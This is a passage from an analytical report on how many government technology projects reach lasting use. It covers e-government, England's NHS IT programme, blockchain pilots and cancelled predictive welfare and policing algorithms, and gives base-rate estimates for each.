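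Electronic benefit payments reached nearly everyone, mostly because the law left people little choice. The US Congress required states in 1996 to replace paper food stamps with payment cards by October 2002, and the last states finished in 2004. The Treasury stopped sending paper cheques to most Social Security recipients in March 2013, after direct deposit had spread voluntarily for decades.

Public purchasing followed a similar course. South Korea opened a single national procurement website in 2002, where agencies publish tenders and companies bid. The European Union required nearly all public buyers to accept electronic bids by October 2018. National portals are now ordinary, but most have been renamed or rebuilt. Britain replaced open.gov.uk, launched in 1994, with UK Online, then Directgov and, in 2012, GOV.UK. The American portal FirstGov.gov, which the United Nations praised in 2003,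 became USA.gov in 2007.

### Why disappointing projects can add up to a successful wave

Agencies try again after projects fail. The FBI spent about $170 million on an electronic case file system and abandoned it in 2005. It started a successor, Sentinel, the next year. When Sentinel also ran late, the FBI took the work away from the main contractor in 2010, and it put the system into use across the bureau in 2012. Counting projects gives one total failure and one late, troubled success, while tracking the function shows that the FBI got electronic case files after about a decade.

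If each attempt has a 15% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.85^5, or 56%. After ten attempts it is 80%. Real attempts are not independent, because an agency may learn from the first failure, which improves the odds, or may have the same weak management each time, which makes five failures in a row more likely than the formula implies. The total cost of an eventual success also includes the money spent on the failed attempts before it.

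Replacement is another reason the two counts differ. Heeks describes a customs system that Ghana got from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Only a tiny minority of customs departments used it, tax evasion continued, and he doubted that it would last. Ghana replaced it from about 2002 and replaced its successor in 2020, but its customs service has been computerised throughout. UNCTAD's software spread to around a hundred countries, some of which had much better results with it. This history would count differently depending on whether a rate covered projects, products or functions.

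Counting projects also gives equal weight to the many small ones that agencies start and the few very large ones. Suppose a government launches 100 services and 85 disappoint, but the 15 that work include tax returns, vehicle registration and pensions. Those 15 could easily handle nine-tenths of the public's dealings with the state, so e-government would have succeeded for most users even though most of its projects had not.

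Finally, governments can require use, or make the alternative less attractive. Britain brought the deadline for paper tax returns forward to the end of October but kept the online deadline at the end of January, and more than half of returns were filed online in the first year of the new rule. In the United States, about 70% of individual returns were already electronic when a law requiring most paid preparers to file electronically began to take effect in 2011, so the law completed a change that was well under way. Private firms don't have this option, which is a reason to expect public systems to gain users more reliably than commercial ones, whatever users think of them.

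The UN report listed 962 internet companies that had shut down between early 2000 and early 2003. It questioned why government projects should work when similar private ones had failed so dramatically, and concluded that they hadn't worked either. The comparison works better now than it did then, because online shopping still grew enormously over the next two decades, mostly through companies that survived the crash or started later.

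### The NHS National Programme for IT

Parts of England's National Programme for IT failed, and other parts became routine. The government conceived it in 2002 to give the National Health Service a shared set of computer systems, including a full electronic record for every patient by 2010. It divided the country into five regions and hired four large contractors to supply them.

By April 2007 the programme was far behind its targets, and Heeks, in a briefing for the University of Manchester's Development Informatics Group, blamed political deadlines. Ministers wanted results before the next election, so officials signed the main contracts in under a year, compared with an industry average of 27 months, and had no time to find out what doctors and nurses needed. Some suppliers adapted American hospital software built around billing, which could not produce the data that NHS managers depended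 on. Heeks took this account largely from an article in *Private Eye*, a magazine often critical of government, but later official findings on the patient records were similarly harsh.

Two of the four contractors had left by 2008. In May 2011 the National Audit Office concluded that the £2.7 billion already spent on detailed records had not been value for money, and it had no confidence that the remaining £4.3 billion would be spent better. The government announced that September that it would dismantle the programme. Most of the other parts carried on:

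| Part | Purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed care records | Full patient records in every hospital, from regional suppliers | National scheme dropped in 2011; some hospitals kept the software they had |
| Summary Care Record | Medicines and allergies, for staff who don't know the patient | Still in use |
| Spine | Identifies patients and passes messages between NHS systems | Rebuilt in 2014; still in use |
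| Electronic Prescription Service | Sends prescriptions from family doctors to pharmacies | Still in use, for more than nine in ten of their prescriptions |
| NHSmail | Secure email for staff | Still in use, with a later supplier |
| Choose and Book | Hospital appointments | Replaced by the NHS e-Referral Service in 2015 |
| N3 | Network linking NHS sites | Replaced by a new network from 2017 |
| Digital X-rays and scans | Stores images and shares them on screen | In every acute hospital trust by the end of 2007; trusts later took over the contracts |

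A forecaster who codes the programme as a single case has to record it as abandoned. Coded as eight cases, it becomes one that the government dropped, four still running and three whose function passed to a successor. The resulting abandonment rate of one in eight is also misleading, because the dropped part, the detailed records, was to take about £7 billion of the planned £11.4 billion, or roughly 60%.

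In 2013 the National Audit Office reported that the programme had cost £7.3 billion by March 2012 and produced benefits of £3.7 billion. The health department expected costs to reach £9.8 billion and benefits £10.7 billion by the time the last systems were retired. Most of those benefits were still to come, and the audit office thought them very uncertain, so the forecast of a small net gain is weak evidence of success. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee ranked the programme among the worst contracting failures in the history of the public sector.

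Heeks acknowledged in 2007 that opinions of the programme might improve with time. Ten years later, few people called it a success, though doctors were using several of its systems every day. In November 2023 NHS England announced that 90% of trusts had an electronic patient record, 13 years after the programme's original deadline. This time, trusts had mostly chosen their own suppliers.

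## Blockchain pilots: why few reached regular use

Many e-government projects failed, but e-government still produced services that most people now use, whereas blockchain has produced far less. In mid-2024 the European Commission's Tech Watch collection held 270 blockchain cases from public bodies. Brizuela and colleagues classed 64% of them (about 173) as pilots and 17% (about 46) as implemented. The rest were in planning or development, or no longer in use. Of the AI cases in the same collection, 40% had been implemented.

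Brizuela and colleagues took the many pilots as a sign that governments were still at an early stage with the technology. That probably explains part of the figure. The European Commission's *European Landscape on the Use of Blockchain Technology by the Public Sector* (2022) listed only 167 cases, and some of those added since must be young projects that have had little time to finish a trial. In 2020, however, the OECD had already called blockchain immature and hoped to see solid examples of mature services within two years, but four years later the typical case was still a pilot.

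### What people found when they looked for results

For the OECD paper *The uncertain promise of blockchain for government*, Lindman, Berryhill and colleagues (2020) set out to study government blockchain services that had gone live and gained users. They expected to find these easily, but found hundreds of inactive projects and so few live services that they asked readers to write in with any they had missed.

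They also went back to a list of more than 200 public-sector blockchain initiatives worldwide, which an Illinois state programme had compiled by 2017. Three years later, few seemed to exist. Quite a few of the listed contacts no longer worked, many of the people involved had moved to other projects, and the Illinois programme itself appeared dormant. They gave no exact count, but an appendix to the review indicates the scale. It lists 14 examples with users, of which three had already stopped or dropped blockchain and a fourth was in limited testing. Even if all 14 had come from the Illinois list, they would have made up about 7% of it.

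Blockchain projects in development aid looked no better. In 2018 three evaluation specialists, John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, searched online for the results of 43 blockchain projects whose backers had made large claims for them, and found no documentation. They then approached several blockchain firms by email, telephone and in person, but none would share data. *Blockchain Use Case Failure* (Vota, 2018) reported this under a headline about 43 projects and zero impact. Burg objected in a comment below the article that the three had not been trying to debunk anything.

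He had a point, since a project can do some good without anyone writing it up. But the search does show that published evidence was rare. If 7% of such projects had published results, a random sample of 43 would have only about a 4% chance of containing none (0.93^43 ≈ 0.04). The sample wasn't random, but it favoured well-publicised projects, which should have made evidence easier to find. FinDev Gateway's *Closing the “Blockchain for Development” Evidence Gap* (2018) similarly criticises start-ups for being quick to announce successful pilots, often without figures to support them.

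### Who ended the best-known projects

For American states, the main account is StateScoop's *What happened with blockchain in state government?*, a news article based on interviews with state technology chiefs. It gives no count to support its judgement that most initiatives had withered. Several states did not reply when the reporter asked about defunct programmes. Lindman and colleagues followed most of the other cases below up to 2020.

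| Project | Purpose | Last documented state | Who ended it, and how openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware, from 2016 | Ledger software for the state's own processes | Reportedly built, never in use | Governor John Carney backed away from his predecessor's plan; StateScoop mentions no formal closure |
| Illinois task force | Finding uses for blockchain in state government | Found none | It lapsed; the state's technology chief told a reporter |
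| Vermont | Tracking hemp from seed to sale | On hold | The state, which judged the supplier too inexperienced; its technology chief told a reporter |
| Swedish land registry, from 2017 | Property sales | Working pilot, suspended in 2018–19 | The consortium behind it, with published reports |
| Tel Aviv local currency, 2019 | Supporting local businesses | Gone after about four months | The supplier, in a public statement |
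| Groningen vouchers | Discounts for people on low incomes | In use, without blockchain | A new supplier, after a public tender |
| Georgian land registry | Time-stamping property titles | 1.5 million titles by 2020 | No reported end by 2020 |
| Estonian integrity system | Detecting changes to government records | In use in 2020 | No reported end by 2020 |
| European Blockchain Services Infrastructure | Shared network for EU public services | Passing to a new body | Not ended |

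Only the people responsible for the projects in Sweden and Tel Aviv published an account of how the projects ended. The three American states' projects might have disappeared from the record if a reporter had not asked about them.

The Tel Aviv coin never ran on a blockchain. Colu, the company behind it, kept the coin on an ordinary central server and planned to move it to the Ethereum blockchain later, but withdrew before doing so, citing regulatory and technical difficulties. A forecaster who counts every project labelled "blockchain" would record the coin as a failure of the technology, although the main obstacle was financial regulation.

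Groningen, a Dutch city, had at least six blockchain projects between 2016 and 2019, including vote counting, shared parking rights and a register of people in debt. Four never got beyond a concept and two ran as trials. One trial, a pass that gives low-income residents discounts on culture and sport, grew to more than 20,000 registered users who used over 4,000 vouchers a month. Residents showed a code on a phone, the provider scanned it, and the software checked that the voucher was valid and unused. This cut fraud by preventing anyone from using a voucher twice, which a central database can also do. When the city put the contract out to tender without requiring blockchain, the winner used conventional technology.

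One of Groningen's six ideas reached regular use, and none stayed on blockchain. Lindman and colleagues still count the pass as a success because it had run on blockchain for about three years. A forecast about blockchain should record the pass as abandoned, although a forecast about the service would count it as surviving.

The European Blockchain Services Infrastructure (EBSI) is harder to classify. The Commission and the member states chose its first four uses in 2019: proving that documents are unaltered, diplomas, digital identity, and data sharing between tax and customs authorities. In May 2024 the Commission set up a consortium of member states, called EUROPEUM, to take over and extend the network. The new owner and legal basis suggest that the project is continuing, but they don't show how many public bodies issue or check documents through the network in their ordinary work.

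### A registry already has a trusted keeper

Blockchain solves the problem of keeping a common record when the parties who need it can't agree on anyone to keep it. Bitcoin's users had this problem because they wanted money without a bank. Land registries don't have it because the law already names the registry as the keeper. A sale takes effect when the registry records it, and courts consult the registry to determine who owns a house.

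In the Swedish trial, buyers, sellers and the other parties to a sale could follow the same steps on a shared ledger, but they still had to trust the land registry, Lantmäteriet, to guarantee who owned the property and that the sale was valid. In Groningen, the city still decided who qualified for a voucher. Copying the record to several computers protects it against some kinds of tampering but not against false entries. If an official registers a forged sale, every copy will include it.

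A flowchart from the US Department of Homeland Security, which Lindman and colleagues reprint, is useful here. Its criteria for using a blockchain include whether:

- several parties need one consistent store of data;
- more than one of them adds to it;
- nobody will ever change or delete an entry;
- the entries contain no sensitive personal data;
- the parties have trouble agreeing who should control the store;
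- they want a tamper-proof log.

A land registry meets the first two and probably the last. It fails the others because registers contain personal data, officials have to amend the entries, and nobody disputes who is in charge. According to FinDev Gateway, decision models of this kind favour a simpler central database in the clear majority of cases.

Much of the benefit reported from pilots came from replacing paper. Registering a Swedish property transfer could take up to six months, and the consultancy working on the project put the potential savings at up to €100 million. Lindman and colleagues attribute many of the gains to digitising an analogue process, and found the added value of blockchain over other software hard to identify. An agency will see a large improvement if it compares a blockchain with paper, but may see hardly any if it compares it with an ordinary database.

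### Officials must be able to correct errors

Public records need correcting when clerks mistype names, courts overturn sales, or people die without passing on their passwords. Correcting a blockchain record means adding a new entry, and somebody needs the authority to add it even if the listed owner objects. In a public register that is the registry or a court, so a blockchain register still needs a central authority.

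Privacy law adds a second difficulty. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights to correct personal data and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. It came into force during the Swedish project, which also had to deal with rules on paper copies and signatures. The easiest solution is to keep personal data off the blockchain by storing each record in a normal database and putting only a short code, calculated from the record, on the ledger. The database is then the actual register, and the blockchain is used only to check whether records have been changed. This design is sensible but much more modest than the plans to run land registers and benefits on shared ledgers.

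### Many bodies must join before anyone gains

A shared ledger is of little use to the first organisation that joins. Suppose a property sale involves five organisations and each has a 70% chance of being on the new system. All five will be on it in only 17% of sales (0.7^5 = 0.168). Staff have to use the old process for the rest, so every member pays for two systems. Even if each organisation had a 90% chance of being on the new system, all five would be on it in only 59% of sales. Each organisation therefore does best by waiting for the others to join. A pilot doesn't reveal this problem because all its partners have already agreed to take part.

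A government can break the deadlock by ordering everyone to join, but a body with the power to do that can usually run a central database itself. The Swedish consortium is a partial exception. Lindman and colleagues thought other participants might not like one actor controlling the whole sales process, unless that actor were the land registry.

The Center for Global Development's *Blockchain and Economic Development* makes this argument more broadly, about payments, identity, property rights and aid. It argues that blockchain might bring large gains in some uses, but that the main obstacles often lie outside the technology.

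### The OECD's success and non-success factors

Lindman and colleagues used case studies, interviews and earlier research to list five factors that help a project succeed and three that hold it back. They defined success as a live service with some acceptance among users.

| Factor | Effect | Meaning | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear value proposal | Helps | The project meets a specific need | Groningen's vouchers reduced fraud |
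| Appropriate technology | Helps | Blockchain suits the task | Malta's academic certificates |
| Stakeholder management | Helps | The team identifies and involves the bodies it depends on | Sweden's employment agency and the insurer Axa |
| User focus | Helps | Users help to design the service | Estonian agencies choose how much of the system to adopt |
| Experimentation | Helps | The team tests options and changes course | Groningen's annual technology contest |
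| Disruptiveness | Hinders | The project upsets existing services or markets | Tel Aviv's currency |
| Limited scalability | Hinders | The design can't handle wider use | Sweden's land registry |
| Legal uncertainty | Hinders | Rules are unclear or changing | Sweden's land registry |

The list is plausible, but it is weak evidence for prediction. Lindman and colleagues call their observations preliminary and partly anecdotal, and they did not study the hundreds of inactive projects in detail, so the failures may also have had clear goals and attentive managers. Most of the factors would apply to any IT project, and "appropriate technology" is easier to recognise once a project has worked. Disruptiveness and legal uncertainty are more useful to a forecaster, because an outsider can judge both before launch.

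The review also applies a more demanding test, adapted from one that the consultancy Deloitte devised for AI and similar technologies. Blockchain is viable if it can do the job, valuable if it brings clear benefits, and vital if the service could not run without it. Groningen's vouchers were only viable. The review calls a scholarship system in Karnataka, India, vital, but also says that a similar system could work without blockchain, which makes it valuable at most by the review's own definition.

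### Where blockchain did work

Estonia has the strongest case for using a blockchain. After large cyberattacks in 2007, its government wanted to know immediately if anyone, including its own staff, altered official records. Its system keeps a short code for each record on a ledger run by the Estonian company Guardtime. If someone alters a record, its code no longer matches the one on the ledger.

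Estonia's succession register, which deals with inheritance, began using the system in 2012. By 2020 the system also covered health, property, business and court records, and the platform's own count was more than 60 services. The records stay in ordinary databases, so officials can correct them, and the system logs each change. Agencies can adopt it one at a time. Some enthusiasts would not call it a blockchain, since Estonia developed it before Bitcoin and stores only codes on it, but excluding it would remove the best example of a lasting system from the record.

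Academic credentials work in much the same way. In Malta, a university gives a graduate a digital certificate and writes its code to a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's, and an employer can then check the certificate against the code. One university can start alone, without waiting for other organisations to join. Brizuela and colleagues found that implemented blockchain cases were most concentrated in education certification, and 18 local institutions in Singapore adopted a similar platform, OpenCerts. Issuing certificates is easier than getting them checked, however, and Lindman and colleagues could not establish how many employers or other universities checked Malta's. An ordinary digital signature can also prove who issued a document, so the blockchain mainly adds a date and a record that survives outside the university's own computers.

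Scholarship money explains the rapid uptake of Karnataka's system better than the technology does. Students needed verified documents to receive state scholarships, and within about five months of its launch in November 2019 the system held 1.35 million of them. The state used these documents in paying out $260 million.

*Blockchain public sector use cases in the EU*, by Rodríguez Müller, Bosch and Tangi, describes two further applications, one that verifies satellite and other Earth observation data and one that issues academic credentials. It reports gains in data integrity, security and efficiency. Germany's development agency, GIZ, found that a few simple applications, such as time-stamping and sending money across borders, succeeded in practice, but that complex ones had low adoption. The successes thus come mostly from narrow tasks in which blockchain supports a conventional system.

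The UN Development Programme (UNDP) is now the most active public advocate of wider use. UNDP's *New Tech, New Partners* (2026) presents 42 uses in payments, climate finance, identity and other fields, ranging from early pilots to deployments. In Haiti and the Gambia, pilots sent bulk payments directly to people's digital wallets. UNDP's *Digital payments that work under real constraints* sets three tests for such trials: whether money reached people digitally, whether they could spend it in everyday conditions, and whether partners could see a reliable record. These are good tests of whether a payment system works, but they don't measure whether a ministry will still be paying for it in five years.

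UNDP's *SDG Blockchain Accelerator* (2026) reports that its programme for developing such projects produced 46 solutions in 2025, of which 12 had entered real-world testing. Many lacked the money, partners or operational support to get past the pilot stage. The programme's funding comes largely from the treasury of Cardano, a blockchain network, and several other blockchain organisations are partners. These organisations have an interest in the results, and their money may not last as long as a public service has to. UNDP intends to require future projects to belong to an existing country programme with at least a year of operating support. It is also moving some payment pilots into wider use under a partnership that ends in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UNDP moves to scale blockchain-based digital payments after successful pilots*. The end of that partnership will be a fair test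 of whether payments can reach regular use, which land registries did not.

### A range for the share that reached regular use

Tech Watch's 17% is the best starting figure, but the true share could be higher or lower. Some of its pilots will advance, and if one in ten of the 173 did, the share would rise to about 23%. But systems listed as "implemented" may not be in regular use. If a quarter of those 46 were only trials or have since lapsed, the share would fall to about 13%. The collection also leaves out poorly documented projects, which are probably less successful than average. If it missed 170 projects, none of them in use, the true share would be 46 in 440, or about 10%. The Illinois list suggests an even lower figure for the earliest projects.

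A reasonable estimate is that 5% to 20% of blockchain pilots reached regular use, with about 10% as the best single figure. This range applies mainly to Europe and North America. Two of the largest systems in the OECD review were in the Indian state of Karnataka and the Chinese province of Guangdong, which had registered more than 10 million invoices on a blockchain, but the counts above give little information about how many projects failed in India or China. The range also counts services like Groningen's as having reached regular use, even though Groningen's later stopped using blockchain. There is even less evidence on lasting use. Of the projects in the table, only Estonia's had a documented run of more than five years by 2020.

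## Big data and predictive systems: what was cancelled and what stayed

Most blockchain pilots ended without public notice. Agencies' reasons for dropping predictive systems are better documented, because a high score can lead to someone being investigated, and people who object go to journalists, regulators and courts. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, is the largest collection of these cases. It describes 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand cancelled or paused.

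### Sixty-one endings and their reasons

The team did most of its research between February and September 2020. It asked academics and campaign groups in each country for examples, and searched news reports, government documents and websites by keyword. It counted any technical system that helped or replaced human decision-making. It then studied 12 cases in depth, four each in fraud detection, child welfare and policing, and interviewed 23 people.

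Policing and justice account for 32 of the 61 cases, welfare and benefit fraud for 12, child protection for 5, education for 4 and immigration for 3. Finance, health, border control and a smart-city project make up the other five. More than half the cases, 33, come from North America.

Facial recognition inflates the policing figure, because a city that bans a tool its police never used hasn't abandoned a system. Seventeen of the 32 policing cases concern facial recognition, and the team coded 18 of all 61 cases as pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, though some police forces may have tried the technology first. Of the other 43 cases, 3 ended during development, 9 after a pilot and 31 after the system had gone into use. Agencies seem to have stopped late, but outsiders are also far more likely to hear about a working system than about one abandoned during development.

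Most systems ended for more than one reason, so the counts overlap:

| Reason | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
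| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the product | 3 |

These add up to 147 reasons, or 2.4 per system. The most common was doubt about effectiveness, meaning that officials or politicians questioned whether the system did its job. Redden and colleagues have no category for cost, so a tool that cost more than it saved probably falls under effectiveness. Of the 19 cases of legal action, nine were city council ordinances against facial recognition or predictive policing, and the other ten were lawsuits and formal complaints.

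### Why the list gives no cancellation rate

All 61 systems on the list ended, so it doesn't show how many similar systems continued. The 12 endings in fraud detection and 5 in child protection therefore don't establish which kind of tool is the riskier investment. If governments had run 300 fraud tools and 10 child-protection tools, for example, the cancellation rates would be 4% and 50%.

The search method is also more likely to find endings that drew publicity. Suppose agencies ended 100 systems, 30 after press criticism and 70 quietly, and researchers found 90% of the first group but only 20% of the second. They would have 27 publicised cases and 14 quiet ones, and would conclude that press criticism preceded about two-thirds of endings when the true share was 30%. Media and civil society criticism is therefore probably overrepresented in the counts relative to all endings, while expired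 contracts and lost budgets are probably underrepresented.

### Distrust, a court ruling and a failed evaluation

England's care.data programme ended before anyone could use its data to make predictions. NHS England planned to copy coded records from family doctors into a national database, link them to hospital records, and let planners and researchers use the linked data. Patients were included unless they opted out. In January 2014 the health service sent a leaflet to households, but fewer than a third of adults in a BBC poll the next month remembered getting it. News that an insurance industry group had earlier bought hospital data damaged the programme further, and NHS England postponed the start.

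More than a million people opted out of care.data, a programme to collect GP records in England in a central database. The government closed it in July 2016, when Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, published her review of consent and data security. Nobody had shown that the database would fail technically. In 2021 the government tried again under another name, and about a million more people opted out within weeks. Ministers postponed the plan without setting a new date.

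A court ruling ended the Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication). From 2014, the law let public bodies combine their data on the residents of a chosen district, including work, tax, benefits, debt and housing records. Software compared each person's data with a risk model and flagged people who seemed worth investigating. In 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that SyRI had not yet exposed any fraud.

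Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued over SyRI. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had kept the risk model secret, so neither residents nor the court could check its assessments. The government did not appeal. SyRI counts as abandoned, and as harmful because the court found a breach of rights, although the judges did not find that anyone had wrongly lost a benefit. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data sharing between agencies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

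Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a list of people at risk of violence, had a long decline. The first version, in 2013, named 426 people whom the police considered especially likely to shoot someone or be shot, largely because officers had arrested them alongside people who later became homicide victims. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared them with similar people who were not on the list. The people on the list were no less likely to become shooting victims, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had received little guidance on what to do with the names, so the evaluation could not show what a well-run programme would achieve.

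RAND published its results in 2016. By then the police had moved on to newer versions, which eventually scored nearly 400,000 people, so they could reply that the evaluation was out of date. They shut the programme down in November 2019. Two months later the city's inspector general criticised the reliability of the scores and their use of arrests that had not led to convictions. The programme ran for three years after an unfavourable evaluation, which matters when forecasting whether a system will close by a given date.

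Other police forces acted on weak results sooner. The German state of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an independent review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was testing, and used the findings in deciding not to adopt it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city had more reason than most to be careful. A fraud algorithm played a central part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Rotterdam suspended its own welfare model after journalists reported that it was biased. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reconstructs the project from the model's code, test data and interviews.

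The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model that let staff inspect its reasoning. They considered the model fair if people who had done nothing wrong were investigated at similar rates, whatever their background.

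In its first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as other applicants. The team gave some past cases more weight and others less, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

The city then ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications, while a member of staff also reviewed each one. The model was supposed to flag fewer applicants but flagged more, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the files that deserved a closer look. The bias had also changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but in November 2023 the responsible alderman told the council he was stopping the pilot. The city estimated the cost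 at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The model did poorly, but the pilot was useful because it caught problems that the laboratory tests had missed. The city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they too wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, so the process Amsterdam went back to had a known bias. A benefits recipients' council had opposed the experiment from early on, pointing out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

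Even this unusually open case has three possible end dates. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register gives September 2023, the alderman spoke in November, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the city shelved the project in autumn 2024. The register entry, last edited in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at judging applications.

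### The Dutch probation service in 2026

In February 2026 the Dutch probation service stopped using its algorithms for predicting reoffending after justice ministry inspectors found serious errors. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the service had used them in about 44,000 cases a year, and that judges relied on the resulting reports for sentencing and early release. One tool, Oxrec, was based on old data about Swedish prisoners. Since 2018 the service had also been using the formulas for suspects and convicted people the wrong way round. In most cases the tool underestimated the risk.

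The director called the findings "very confrontational". The service has paused Oxrec but has not confirmed abandoning it, and is reviewing whether to use such tools at all. Researchers had warned the ministry in 2020 about Oxrec's use of postcodes, but this did not lead to the discovery of the swapped formulas. The tool was in regular use for about eight years while giving wrong answers.

Other systems are retired without attracting attention. An algorithm in the Dutch register estimated how likely digging work was to cause damage, to help inspectors decide where to look. Its entry, last changed in March 2026, lists it as out of use.

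### How often agencies drop such systems

British councils are one of the few groups that provide a usable total against which to count cancellations. From the early 2010s many of them bought "risk-based verification", software that scored claims for housing benefit and council tax support by their resemblance to past fraud. People with low scores could send copies of documents, while those with high scores might have to produce originals or receive a home visit. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the national welfare ministry, expected councils to class about 20% of claims as high risk and 25% as medium, regardless of how much fraud there was.

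Big Brother Watch (2021), a British privacy campaign group, sent more than 2,000 freedom of information requests to over 400 local authorities and found that more than 50 councils still used the software, while about 30 had dropped it in four years. The New Statesman reports this as a fall from around 80 councils to 50. About 38% of the councils using it therefore stopped within four years, or 11% a year. At that rate, 44% would stop within five years (1 − 0.89^5).

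The starting number is uncertain. According to Big Brother Watch's *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, one in three councils once used the software. Britain has about 408 councils, so that would be about 136 users, and a fall to 50 would mean 63% had stopped, though over a longer period. The councils were also far from independent cases, because most bought from the same few suppliers and faced the same change in national policy. Eighty councils using two or three products give much less information than eighty different systems would.

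Their reasons were more ordinary than those on the list of 61. One council found that the tool had "yet to realise most of its predicted financial efficiencies". Universal Credit was gradually replacing housing benefit for people of working age, so councils had fewer claims to score. The Guardian's 2019 article *One in three councils using algorithms to make welfare decisions* reports that North Tyneside dropped its system because most claims marked high risk were not, and payments had been wrongly delayed. Hackney gave up a tool for predicting child abuse because of poor data. Sunderland let a £4.5 million data contract with the American company Palantir lapse. It said it had always planned to, and it did not know how much the work had saved.

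Bias is not known to have driven most of these decisions. The UK's data protection regulator later examined councils' benefit algorithms and found no evidence of discrimination or unlawful use, according to Local Government Lawyer.

The Dutch national audit office's survey provides a better denominator because it asked organisations to list all their systems, including those they had stopped. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers 70 bodies, all of which replied. They reported 433 systems that learn from data. Only 73 were generative AI, so most belong to the same family as the predictive systems above. The full Dutch text, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), lists 120 as in use, 167 as running experiments, 141 as ended and 5 as unknown. Of the 141, 121 were experiments and 20 had been in use.

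| Group | Ended | Total | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK councils using fraud scoring, four years to 2021 | about 30 | about 80 | 38% |
| Dutch systems that had reached use, by 2024 | 20 | 140 | 14% |
| Dutch systems past the experimental stage, or dropped during it, by 2024 | 141 | 261 | 54% |

The 14% has a 95% interval of about 9% to 21%, which accounts only for chance. The long-run rate is probably higher, because many of the 120 surviving systems were young and staff may have forgotten older ones that had closed. The audit office asked about experiments over the previous five years and did not check the answers. The last row implies that at most 46% of the systems whose trials had ended were still in use. The true share is probably lower, since some working systems may have skipped the experimental stage or predated the five-year period.

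The reasons for ending these systems differ sharply from those on the Data Justice Lab's list. The organisations said that 82 of the 141 ended systems (58%) had performed as expected or better, and about a quarter had performed worse. They ended some because they lacked the staff to develop them further, and others because a model predicted too poorly or the legal department advised against it. Organisations have some incentive to overrate their own experiments. Even so, a typical system on this complete list was an experiment that ended because nobody had time to continue it, and newspapers are unlikely to cover such endings.

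Public registers can't yet replace such a survey. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) counted 1,450 published descriptions in June 2026, including 653 "impactful" algorithms and 41 high-risk AI systems. It does not count them by status, though a researcher could do so from the individual entries, which state whether a system is in use. The register also misses most early endings. In 2024 it contained only 22 of the 433 systems that the auditors found. According to a letter from the Dutch government (2025), the register grew from 675 entries to 1,000 between January and September 2025, at least partly because agencies were registering older systems.

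### Tax scoring and record matching

Tax offices were scoring taxpayers long before the term "big data" was common. The US Internal Revenue Service has used a statistical score to help choose returns for audit since about 1970. Britain's tax authority has used Connect, which links tax returns with bank, property and other records, since 2010. The Dutch government counted 84 impactful algorithms in its tax administration in 2025.

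The score has probably lasted this long partly because tax auditors can measure whether it works. An audit usually shows within a year or two whether any tax was unpaid, and the money recovered pays for the software. The American service also audits some returns chosen at random, which gives it a more representative sample to learn from than the returns officials already suspected.

A system can be in use for a long time and still be unfair. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the Internal Revenue Service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, largely because of how it selected claims for a tax credit for low earners. The agency said it would change how it selected those claims, but it kept the scoring.

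Matching records is simpler than scoring people. Britain's National Fraud Initiative has compared public bodies' files every two years since 1996, for instance to find pensions still being paid to people who have died. An official can check a match in minutes, but has no specific claim to check in a score of 80 out of 100. Matching goes wrong when an agency treats a match as proof, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did with income records.

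Fraud scoring in British welfare also continued after councils withdrew from it. The DWP itself now scores everyone who receives housing benefit and sends councils the 400,000 or so claims it considers most likely to be wrong, which they have had to review since 2022. In the pilot, 68% of high-risk claims involved an overpayment, but Big Brother Watch found that only 34% of reviews in regular use led to any change in payment. A count of council software would show fraud scoring in decline, even though the number of people scored may have risen.

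The DWP also runs models that check Universal Credit claims, for example for undeclared savings or partners. The Big Issue reports that staff no longer routinely suspend claims that the software flags. Criticised systems are commonly kept but used differently, and neither "abandoned" nor "lasting" describes that outcome accurately.

### The Allegheny child welfare tool

Several predictive tools in child protection were cancelled early. Of the four cases that Redden and colleagues studied in depth, only Illinois had put its tool into regular use before stopping. Denmark, New Zealand and the London borough of Hackney decided against theirs before reaching that stage. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, is the main example of an agency that adopted a tool and kept it. It has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016.

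When someone phones the county to report possible neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The tool searches the county's linked records, including earlier child welfare cases, jail stays and use of public services, and gives a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely a court is to remove the child from home within two years. If the score is above a certain level, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides it.

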